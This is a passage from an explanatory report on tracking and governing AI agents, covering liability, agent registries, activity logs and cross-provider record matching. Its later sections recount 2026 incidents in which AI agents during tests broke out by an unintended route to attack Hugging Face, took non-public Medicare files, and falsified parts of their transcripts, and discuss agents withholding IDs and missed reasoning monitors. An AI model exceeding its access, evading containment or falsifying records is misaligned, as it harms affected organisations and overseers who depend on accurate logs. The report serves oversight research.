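Even a chain of tokens that works perfectly may lead to the name of someone who did not decide on the agent's action. Attribution establishes whose agent acted, and liability determines who must pay compensation or face other legal consequences. A person decided on the action only if they considered and chose either the action itself or something specific enough to determine it.

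South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its online chatbot had given. It lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. The answer was easy to attribute to the airline because the chatbot was on its website. Air Canada's liability did not depend on finding an employee who had decided to give that answer.

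Suppose a company makes a manager responsible for purchasing agents that take 10,000 actions a day, and nobody reviews any of those actions. Every order carries valid tokens that link it to her, so attribution is complete, and she or the company may be liable for all of the orders. Yet she could not have considered each action even if she had tried, because an eight-hour day would give her less than three seconds for each.

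The manager's instructions determine how far she decided on all 10,000 at once when she signed the delegation token. If she told an agent to order the same toner whenever fewer than three cartridges remained, she settled nearly everything in advance. If she told it to keep the office supplied for under $500 a week, the agent chooses what to buy, when, and from whom. Both instructions could produce a token with the same name and spending limit, so the token shows what the agent was free to do but not how much of the choice the manager made herself.

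A company could ask people to approve individual actions and record their answers. Chan and colleagues propose oversight layers, which detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let a person step in. These layers could record a user's explicit approval of an action that later harms someone. The OpenID Foundation describes a way to send such requests to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work, but warns that people who receive thousands of requests will start to approve them by reflex. If a manager approved 10,000 orders in an hour, she would have considered hardly any of them. The time she spent on each order would be better evidence of her oversight than the number she approved.

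Every action an agent takes can be traced to an accountable person even if no human decided anything beyond the initial grant of authority. Every agent in an economy could have a verified principal while people handed over more and more of their decisions, and this shift would not be visible from the identity records alone.

### Liability as a reason to keep control

Defenders of identity binding can reply that a responsible person has a reason to stay involved. If the manager must pay for the agents' mistakes, she will limit what they may do or check their work. According to Kolt, liability for unsafe agents aims to compensate the people they harm and to make developers and operators more cautious. Penalties have to fall on people and companies because fines and prison would not deter an AI agent, which does not by default value money or freedom.

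Kolt looks for guidance in the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, but does not claim that it applies directly to AI. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary of this law, a principal is liable for wrongful acts within the agent's actual authority and for harm caused by negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a company that left 10,000 actions a day unread might be liable for failing to supervise them. The traditional rule covers only foreseeable harm, however, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

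Kolt quotes a warning that if a principal's liability depends on how much control they exercise, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents. A duty to supervise removes that loophole. A developer, a deployer and a user may all have contributed to the harm. To decide which of them should pay, Kolt would consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A delegation token identifies the user, who may have had the least ability to prevent the harm, so a court would also need to know who built and ran the agent.

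Even with a good rule, supervision may cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 causes $5,000 of damage. The company can expect to pay an average of $500 a day in compensation. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each action, reviewing them all costs $5,000 a day. A company that cares only about money would pay the compensation. Kolt also doubts that people can monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Other AI agents could monitor them, but those agents can fail in the same ways, and the company would then have delegated the supervision too.

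Limiting agents costs much less than supervising them. The manager could reduce each agent's budget to $100, or have someone read only the largest orders, and delegation tokens would help her enforce both. The reply is therefore partly right, because liability gives principals a good reason to cap the damage an agent can do. But it gives them less reason to resume making decisions themselves, since an agent with a small budget can still make all 10,000 choices.

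Liability is even weaker when harm is spread thinly. No single applicant or company could have detected the biased hiring agent, so nobody would have known to sue. A court can order a company to pay for a wrongful purchase, but nobody has grounds to sue a thousand companies that each delegate lawfully, even if together they have delegated more than their society would have chosen.

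## Registries of agents

An agent registry is a maintained list of agents that others can consult to check who or what an agent is. For example, a shop that receives an agent's ID or delegation token needs somewhere to look it up. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) defines a registry more broadly, as an authoritative system that stores agents' cryptographic identifiers, descriptions of their capabilities, information about whether to trust them, and audit logs. People use "registry" for lists with very different purposes.

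A registry could help with aggregate oversight because anyone with access can count its entries, but whether that count is informative about delegation depends on what each entry represents.

### Four kinds of registry

A directory helps people and agents find other agents and tools. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, developers publish a file called an agent card at a standard address on their own website. The card lists the agent's name, network address and basic capabilities. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains that anyone can fetch the card directly, so A2A needs no central list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does have a central registry, but it lists servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI models.

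*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory modelled on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. An agent that needs a translator, for example, would query the service, which would search a database of registered agents, their capabilities and their security policies. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) also describes a search by capability, spread across several linked directories. In the NANDA index, an entry leads to a separate signed record of facts about the agent. An entry can also point to a company's own registry, which *Beyond DNS* (2025) calls a quilt arrangement. A count of index entries alone would then miss the agents in the company's registry.

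Directories provide weak evidence about owners. People can log in to the NANDA index with a Google account to create, change or delete their own entries, but the account may not lead to a legal name. *TessIndex* (2026) finds that NANDA does not fully define a record that binds an agent to its owner. *AgentHub* (2025) judges that ANS, NANDA and the MCP registry provide necessary functions but not everything a registry needs. Directories also list only agents whose developers want others to find them. The agent that bought the walking boots offers no service to anyone else, so it needs no entry.

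An organisation can also keep an internal register of its own agents. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, include one in the minimum controls for a small or medium-sized company, along with a business owner, a technical owner, a statement of purpose and a way to shut the agent down. Some cloud vendors sell such directories. A register includes only the agents that employees report or software detects. *Law at the Speed of AI* claims, without giving a figure, that most organisations have unapproved agents in use and that directors are often unaware of them.

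Some registers exist because a law requires them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Once the relevant duties apply, a provider must register such a system before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use one must register that use too, but private employers generally do not have to. The biased hiring agent would therefore have one entry however many companies used it. The entry would show who made the system and what it was for, but not how many hiring decisions employers had handed over to it.

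Finally, legal scholars have proposed registries that would link every agent to a legally responsible owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Straits Times report from 4 November 2026 that Singapore was assessing the need for a national registry and exploring whether it could adapt the Domain Name System to track agents. The table compares the four kinds of registry, with two rows for the legal proposals because they register different things.

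| Registry | Unit | Who enters it | What someone verifies | Who can read it | Retired agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | An agent or tool that offers a service | Its developer or owner | Varies from control of a website to a signed certificate | Usually anyone | The owner deletes the entry or, in some designs, stops renewing it |
| Internal register | Whatever the organisation counts as one agent | Its employees | Whatever its own rules require | Its staff, and auditors it admits | The organisation decides |
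| EU database | A high-risk AI system | The provider; public authorities add their use | The provider declares that the system complies, usually without an outside check | The public, except for areas such as policing and migration | The provider marks the system as withdrawn or recalled |
| Proposed A-corp registry | A legal entity that AI agents run | Its human owner | The owner's identity and the entity's keys | Anyone who deals with the entity | The entry lasts as long as the entity; permissions can expire |
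| Proposed independent registry | An agent, with a child entry for each sub-agent | The legal person responsible | That person's identity | Anyone can check an entry, but the registrar holds the identity | The registry records revocations, and child entries outlast the sub-agents |

### Companies that AI agents run

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's models and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

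Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two problems in identifying AI agents. Thin identity means tying each action to a human principal. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with coherent goals. They want thick identity so that the law can penalise an agent itself when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Similarly, if a shop's employee commits a murder that the shop could not have foreseen, the law punishes the employee.

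Because AI systems can be copied, merged and combined into teams that span several companies, it is very hard to say directly which of them form one agent. The paper therefore proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would manage. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would treat anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not argue in its defence that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

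Incentives are then supposed to create the boundaries between agents. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. The system that has the A-corp's master key will therefore give wide permissions only to systems that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest. If it chooses badly, the systems it trusted waste the A-corp's money and the A-corp fails. The A-corps that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals.

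This part of the proposal is speculative. Arbel and colleagues support it with an analogy to ordinary firms, not with an experiment on A-corps. They use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about, so their argument requires AI systems that plan far enough ahead to guard an A-corp's assets, but not ones that have feelings. If an agent just carries out one errand after another, the limits of an A-corp will reflect how its human owner arranged the business.

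The registry is easier to assess because it relies on familiar techniques. Suppose an A-corp buys office supplies.

1. The owner registers the A-corp. The registry records the owner, an identifying number and the A-corp's public key.
2. The managing AI holds the private key and issues a limited token to a sub-agent, perhaps for purchases of up to $100.
3. The sub-agent sends the supplier an order with a signed credential.
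4. The supplier gets the public key from the registry and uses it to check the signature.
5. The supplier compares the order with the agent's permissions. The registry could list these by type of asset, amount, market and end date. An order outside them fails, like a card payment above the limit.

The check would take milliseconds and is similar to how web browsers already verify a website's certificate. The supplier learns that the A-corp authorised the order, but not how many AI systems took part. *How to Count AIs* presents this as an advantage of its proposal, which would govern agents without counting them.

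The proposal is less clear about privacy. It would require owners to disclose their ownership and record any change publicly, yet it also compares the credential to a payment card, which does not normally reveal the cardholder's identity to the merchant. If the ownership record is open to all, a supplier could look up the owner. To give owners the same privacy as cardholders, the registry would have to restrict access to owners' names.

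Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand registration voluntarily, but not enough of them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check a credential beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials, some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not pay for checks that might drive customers away. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose requiring agents that take economically significant actions to present A-corp credentials, and requiring businesses to verify them. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

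### Agents as registered objects

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, proposes registering agents as legal objects and reserving legal personhood for people and existing organisations. Its independent registry would serve as the kind of trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested. The registrar would record the identity of the legal person behind each agent, and a shop would learn that identity from the credentials the agent presents.

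Each sub-agent would have an entry under the agent that started it and could have no more authority than that agent. The entry would remain after the sub-agent stopped running, so a company could not escape liability by arguing that the sub-agent no longer exists. If the owner revoked an agent's authority, the credentials of all sub-agents below it would also become invalid.

Blycha and colleagues also argue that a registry's power comes from the law behind it. Outsiders can rely on a company register to find out who the directors are. Under the Torrens system of land registration, the entry itself creates a title that is generally secure against all other claims. An agent registry would need comparable rules to be more than a technical list, so that a business could rely on an entry when deciding whom to hold to a contract.

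This design would reveal more about the structure of delegation than the A-corp registry, which can represent a whole swarm as one entity, but it has not been tested at scale. The paper lists empirical validation and registry governance among its open questions, and acknowledges that the benefit depends on what share of agents people register.

### One company with 3,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 3,000 purchasing agents. Each starts 20 sub-agents a day, and every sub-agent lasts ten seconds.

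A directory might list none of them, because they only buy things. The A-corp registry would probably have one entry, for the A-corp that holds the purchasing budget. The independent registry would have 3,000 agents and, after 30 days, 1.8 million child entries, though on average only about seven sub-agents would be running at once. All of these numbers would be correct, and a newspaper could use them to report that the company had one agent or nearly two million.

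None of them measures how much the company has delegated. If its engineers rewrote the software so that each agent did its own work, the company would stop creating child entries but would still delegate the same purchases. The A-corp registry, by contrast, can miss growth in delegation. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to stop owners from creating one for every instance, and they observe that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But if the company can put all its agents in one A-corp, it can grow from 30 agents to 30,000 without adding an entry.

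The number of distinct owners is harder to distort if the registrar verifies identities. It would show how widely people and companies use agents, though not how heavily each relies on them. In the independent registry, a statistician could also count top-level agents separately from child entries and compare both over time. But a rise in top-level agents might only mean that companies had divided the same work differently.

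### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how much the numbers of agents and owners can differ when registration is free. It was not an official registry, but its accounts linked agents to people. According to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*, users registered a bot and then claimed its account through the social network X.

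Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only 17,000 people were behind them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calculates that this is about 88 agents per person.

Gal Nagli of Wiz said his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Moltbook, the ‘AI-only’ social network may actually be run by humans*. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, one researcher was responsible for a third of the total, and the other owners averaged about 59 agents each. The number of owners may also be inexact, since one person can have several X accounts.

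Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, according to a post by Nagli quoted in Fortune (2026). Many accounts may have done little or nothing. BGR reported more than 2.8 million agents within a few weeks of the launch, whereas *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed posts and comments from about 185,000 active ones. The two figures may cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable share of active accounts. But anyone who used the registered total to measure delegation would have badly overestimated it.

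If each account had needed a verified owner, Nagli could still have registered 500,000 agents, but anyone counting owners could have treated them as one person's experiment. A fee or a limit on registrations would have kept the total down, but could also have led people to run several agents under one account.

### Who to trust, and what goes out of date

Critics of a central registry doubt that anyone deserves enough trust to run it. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) considers three candidates for certifying facts about a network of agents. A person may leave or lose their keys, a single blockchain may halt or split, and an attacker or a government may take over a single running service. He proposes publishing the rules and the evidence so that anyone can redo the calculations and check whether the operator followed its own rules. Because an attacker could invent participants to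 reach any simple threshold, his scheme also requires participants from enough independent groups and caps the influence of any participant or group.

Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs such a system, and acknowledges that one organisation operates its registry. Recalculation could expose an operator that admitted an agent against its own rules, but it would miss an owner who had registered under a convincing false name, because that name would be part of the evidence.

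*How to Count AIs* has a more conventional answer, in which a government or an authority it designates vouches for the keys. Governments already register companies, so this seems workable within one country. Across borders, countries would have to recognise each other's registrations, and Arbel and colleagues concede that such cooperation is slow. Until they agreed on common identifiers, an owner might register the same agent in two countries, and a global total would count it twice.

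Entries can also go out of date. Proposed remedies include renewal in ANS, A-corp permissions that can expire, and letting owners revoke an agent's authority in the independent registry. These remedies protect a shop from old credentials, but they do less to keep a count of agents accurate. Suppose agents last a month, their entries last a year, and owners never cancel one early. Once the registry had been running for a year, eleven out of every twelve entries would describe agents that no longer existed.

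Deleting old entries would correct the current total but destroy evidence that an investigator might need. A registry could instead keep every entry with a start date and an end date, which would keep the total accurate and preserve the evidence. Someone would still have to report the end date. The software that starts a sub-agent could report it automatically, but a person who abandons an agent on her own computer probably wouldn't bother.

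Even an accurate registry lists only which agents exist and what they may do, not what they have done. An agent with permission to spend $10,000 has the same entry whether it made one purchase last year or a thousand yesterday. Proponents reply that their credentials also produce records of activity. Every A-corp action carries a signature, and in Blycha and colleagues' scheme the companies on both sides of a transaction keep matching records of it. But the companies hold those records, so a statistician with only the registry would not see them.

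The registry's operator could learn something about agents' activity by counting lookups. Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues website certificates, used to answer more than four billion requests a day about whether certificates were still valid, according to *How to Count AIs*. A similar count for agents would at least roughly track their use. But a supplier that stored an A-corp's public key after the first order could check later signatures without another lookup, so regular customers would be undercounted. The operator would also learn which businesses dealt with which agents.

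## Activity records and joining them across providers

A registry does not show what the woman's shopping agent did, so anyone who wants to know has to consult the records of the deployer, the shop and the payment company. Premise 3 requires that these records can be joined well enough for a statistician to count each purchase once.

### Monitoring and logging

An activity log may record an agent's inputs from users, tools and other agents, its outputs, and changes to the agent itself, such as a model update. Real-time monitoring software can flag or block problems as they happen without storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately even if the app keeps no chat history. A deployer that promises a business customer to keep no logs can therefore still monitor for abuse.

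Because a monitor must act immediately, it works best with clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on a certain tool. It can also pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Some problems are visible only across several agents. For example, agents may be colluding if many of their prices move together, which a single agent's price increase would not reveal. Detecting this requires identifying which agents took part, but each deployer can see only its own agents.

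A monitor also misses problems that nobody has described yet. Each rejection by the biased hiring agent looks ordinary, so someone has to review many decisions to find the bias, which requires a log.

A deployer could still produce statistics by counting each purchase an agent made and then discarding the details. But counts from different organizations can't be joined. If a deployer counted 10,000 purchases and a shop counted 8,000, the true total could be anything from 10,000 to 18,000, depending on how many purchases both had counted.

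### What to record, and for how long

Companies can keep separate logs of an agent's tool use, its internal reasoning and how it manages its memory. Chan and colleagues expect a deployer's log to be better for studying how a tool affects the agent, and the tool provider's log to be better for studying the tool's effects on the world. Service providers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse.

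A log can hold everything the agent did, a sample, or a short summary. A statistician counting purchases needs about one line for each, giving the agent, the service, the type of action, the time and the amount. An investigator usually needs much more. A deployer might save money by recording only actions that seem significant, but it has to decide in advance which those are. A request for public health statistics would probably not have seemed significant, yet one such request in June 2026 ended with an agent taking files from an Australian government website.

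Detailed logs are expensive to search as well as to store. After an attack by its agents in July, OpenAI began searching its records for similar cases. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the search covered about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day.

Logs also have to outlast the agents they describe, because an agent's actions may cause harm only after it has stopped running. Its user may also start another agent with the same instructions and memory. Chan and colleagues point out that an investigator may then have to combine the two agents' logs and treat the second as a continuation of the first. They suggest recording how long an agent has run, how much computing power it has used and whether it writes to an external memory, since these details help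 show how long its influence might last.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as the hiring agent, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

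Six months could be too short for the hiring agent. If a company keeps logs only for the minimum period and assesses new employees after a year, it will delete the interview logs before it learns that the agent chose badly. A regulator could argue that a hiring system's purpose calls for a longer period. In any case, the Act does not require companies to use a shared identifier for agents, and a shopping agent is not a high-risk system.

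Deployers have offered their customers much shorter retention periods. In 2024, besides the services without logs, Chan and colleagues found providers that let customers delete logs after a certain time. OpenAI's 2025 terms for software developers allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and approved customers could opt out of this retention entirely. The company has kept records of its own tests for longer. In October 2026 it was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

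When someone runs an agent without a deployer, the company that rents out the hardware may be the next best source of activity records. Chan and colleagues suggest that such companies could notice very large deployments because they use so much computing power. A single agent on a rented server would not stand out, and an agent on a home computer would leave records only with the services it used.

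### One person, three deployers, two services

Suppose the woman now uses agents from three deployers. In one week, agent A buys boots from an online shop. Agent B buys a raincoat from the same shop and a ticket from a railway company. Agent C then changes the ticket to a later train. That makes four transactions for one person. For simplicity, assume that the shop and the railway can both tell that they are dealing with agents.

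| Record holder | Transactions in its log | Customers in its log | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 1: boots | 1 | Everything agents B and C did |
| Deployer B | 2: raincoat, ticket | 1 | The boots and the later change to the ticket |
| Deployer C | 1: ticket change | 1 | Which agent bought the ticket |
| Shop | 2: boots, raincoat | 1 | Her instructions and her journey |
| Railway | 2: ticket, ticket change | 1 | Her instructions and her shopping |
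| **Sum of the five logs** | **8** | **5** | |
| **Correct number** | **4** | **1** | |

A statistician who added up the logs would report eight transactions by five people. Every transaction appears twice because the deployer logs the request it sends and the service logs the request it receives. The woman appears as five people because each company gave her a separate account.

The statistician could avoid the first error by using only the deployers' logs. These contain the correct four transactions, but the transactions still appear to come from three customers, and in a larger population the logs would omit every agent that runs without a deployer. The services' logs also contain four transactions, with two customers, but in practice they would omit every purchase in which a shop mistook an agent for a person.

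Matching the logs by time and price might work for an unusual raincoat, but hundreds of people may buy the same train ticket at the same price within a minute. The companies may also count different things. Deployer B's log could contain 40 page requests for a purchase that the shop records as one order.

Different identifiers would correct different errors. If the deployers and the services both stored the same order number, the statistician could reduce the eight transactions to four. Agent IDs in both logs would show that agent B made two of the purchases, and links between agents and any sub-agents would keep the statistician from counting the sub-agents separately. But agents A, B and C would have unrelated IDs, so the statistician still could not tell whether they belonged to one person or three. To learn that they all work for the woman, the statistician would need all three deployers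 to use the same pseudonym for her. An agent ID does not provide this unless someone has also done the identity binding.

Matched records can also help estimate how many transactions are missing from both sets of logs. Suppose deployers list 800 agent purchases at a group of shops, the shops recognise 500, and 400 are on both lists. The deployers therefore recorded 80 per cent of the purchases that the shops recognised. If they also recorded 80 per cent of all agent purchases, the total is 800 ÷ 0.8, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 900 different purchases, so 100 are on neither.

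Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of a later catch are marked. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a purchase's chance of being on the other. Purchases by agents that run on private hardware and imitate human shoppers violate this assumption because they tend to be missing from both lists, so the true total would be higher than 1,000.

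### An attack that two companies recorded

Two incidents in 2026 tested how well companies can match records of a single event when they have strong reasons to try. In the first, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company still did not know which model was responsible.

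OpenAI had the missing information. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate, and on 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents, which had been taking an internal test. It made this public the next day in a first statement, which acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact (OpenAI, 2026).

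Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did on its systems, and OpenAI had a record of whose agents they were. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies had investigated separately, and their staff made the match by talking to each other.

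OpenAI could have known earlier. One of its teams noticed early signs in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem on 5 July did not realise the signs were significant. The company also had software that monitored its models' reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the version in use by late August, not the one that existed in July.

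METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined OpenAI's records together with a researcher from Redwood Research. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They obtained a more complete set of transcripts only on a third visit. Even then, the data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The material was too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, although those agents were often unreliable.

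METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a reason to want a second record from the service, despite the risk of double-counting. An agent that can alter its deployer's log may not be able to alter the service's, so a difference between the two can reveal a problem.

### An intrusion that nobody noticed

The second incident went undetected for much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times dates this to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates it to 19 June, because it was already early morning in eastern Australia. A program that compared dates without adjusting for time zones could count one intrusion as two.

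OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. If the company first knew on 12 August, it took 55 days to discover the intrusion and another 29 to report it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where agency staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

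OpenAI held the decisive record here too. The agency may have had traces of the visit in its own logs, but its systems did not detect anything wrong. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email.

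The company found the intrusion in August only because it had kept the records from June. A 30-day deletion policy would have erased them by mid-July. A customer's agent under a no-logging contract could have carried out the same intrusion and left the deployer with nothing to search. The government would then have had to find the intrusion in its own logs, which it had failed to do.

OpenAI reported a later case much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had enabled it to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Monitoring may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had also decided by then to notify affected organisations before it fully understood what had happened. Without that change, it might still have taken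 weeks to send the email.

### Would an agent ID have helped?

If the agents had presented IDs that named OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it noticed the attack. But an agent acting outside its authority can withhold its ID, and it has a reason to if it expects someone to object.

A deployer could attach the ID to its agents' requests as they leave its network, so that the agents could not omit it. This works only for requests that pass through the point where the deployer attaches the ID. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, so it had no outgoing requests to label, and the agents got out by a route the company had not intended.

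The Medicare case is more favourable to IDs, since looking up public data was part of the agent's task. OpenAI could have labelled those requests, and the agency could later have used the ID to find every page and file the agent had opened. But the agency did not know anything was wrong until September. An ID would have made its investigation after the email easier, but would probably have done little to shorten the 84 days before the email.

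Websites could refuse visitors without an ID, but this would also turn away people and ordinary programs unless they had IDs too, and it would not stop an intruder who bypasses the site's normal access controls. IDs are therefore much better suited to recording ordinary purchases than to finding agents that break the rules. This is less of a problem for measuring delegation, because most delegated tasks are probably permitted. But an estimate based on IDs would leave out rule-breaking, which is the activity people most want to know about.

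### Incident reports

Most of what a deployer cannot see happens after its agent acts. If one company's agent passes harmful code to another company's agent, only the second company can observe the damage. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose incident reporting systems, through which people, companies and other agents could report events that might result in harm. A locally run agent has no deployer to monitor it, but reports from the services and agents it deals with could partly make up for this.

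Such a system would need a way to handle false reports. Agents could write large numbers of convincing ones, and an attacker might use this to distract regulators from a real incident. Requiring those who report to verify their identity would help. An honest report may also be of little use if the agent was anonymous, because the person filing it may have nothing an investigator could follow up. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could therefore prefer to deal with agents that have an ID.

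Reporting their own agents can help companies improve their products but can also damage their reputations. In aviation, confidential reporting makes people more willing to share mistakes, so others can learn from near misses as well as accidents. Chan and colleagues expect that some government intervention will still be needed to hold companies accountable.

Civil society groups already maintain public databases of AI incidents, though in 2025 Chan and colleagues found no mechanism that committed governments or companies to respond to the entries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of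 discovery. California's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent reading unpublished statistics would probably fall outside it. In October, the Australian government was considering a mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome one.

METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which their agents misbehave and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR published the proposal on 28 July, the day before its team first went to OpenAI's offices.

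Their visit also shows a weakness of voluntary access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and stands by its findings. But it admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right to see the records would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

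By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but each organisation knew only about its own case. Anthropic, a competing AI developer, told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. To check this, an outsider would have to compare Anthropic's transcripts with the websites' logs. A common reporting body could at least compare reports from different developers and the organisations affected.

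Incident reports cannot replace cross-provider records of ordinary activity, because nobody files a report if a million people let agents choose their electricity suppliers and nothing goes wrong.

### Connecting data through governments

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments connect three kinds of information about AI systems in use, which different organisations usually hold. The companies that host models usually know how widely companies build a model into their products and how much each industry uses it. The companies that build those products usually know what people do with them. Regulators, researchers or others usually observe the effects on society, including incidents.

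Joining records from different organisations could help a regulator investigate biased hiring. A company that hosts a model might see that recruitment firms use it heavily, without knowing that they use it to reject applicants. The application developers know what their software does but not what their competitors use. A labour regulator receives complaints from applicants who may not know that an AI system was involved. With all three kinds of information, the regulator could see that many employers depended on the same model and check whether complaints against them were more common.

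The proposal lists data that governments could request, such as the number of users, the volume of requests by industry and region, and how often applications let models use tools. Companies would classify their customers by standard industry codes, so a government could combine the companies' figures by industry without identifying individual users.

Totals for each industry can still contain double counts. If a model's host and an application developer both report the same million requests from recruitment firms, an analyst who adds the reports together will count two million. The government could prevent this by collecting request volumes only from hosts and descriptions of use only from application developers. It would still need customer identifiers to tell whether one recruiter had used three products or three recruiters had used one each.

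Governments already obtain comparable data in other fields. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law allows it to compel businesses to answer certain surveys. Stein and colleagues see voluntary cooperation as less burdensome and more flexible than compulsory requests, but warn that the companies on the best terms with the government may provide the most information. That would seriously weaken a count of agents, because the total could rise simply because another company had begun to report.

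Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. Figures by industry could show competitors where demand is growing or where a company has few customers. If people run openly available models on their own hardware, the hosts are too small and scattered for a government to collect data from them at scale.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration links population-wide data on medicines to individual doctors' observations and uses the results to add warnings to drugs or withdraw them. Accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

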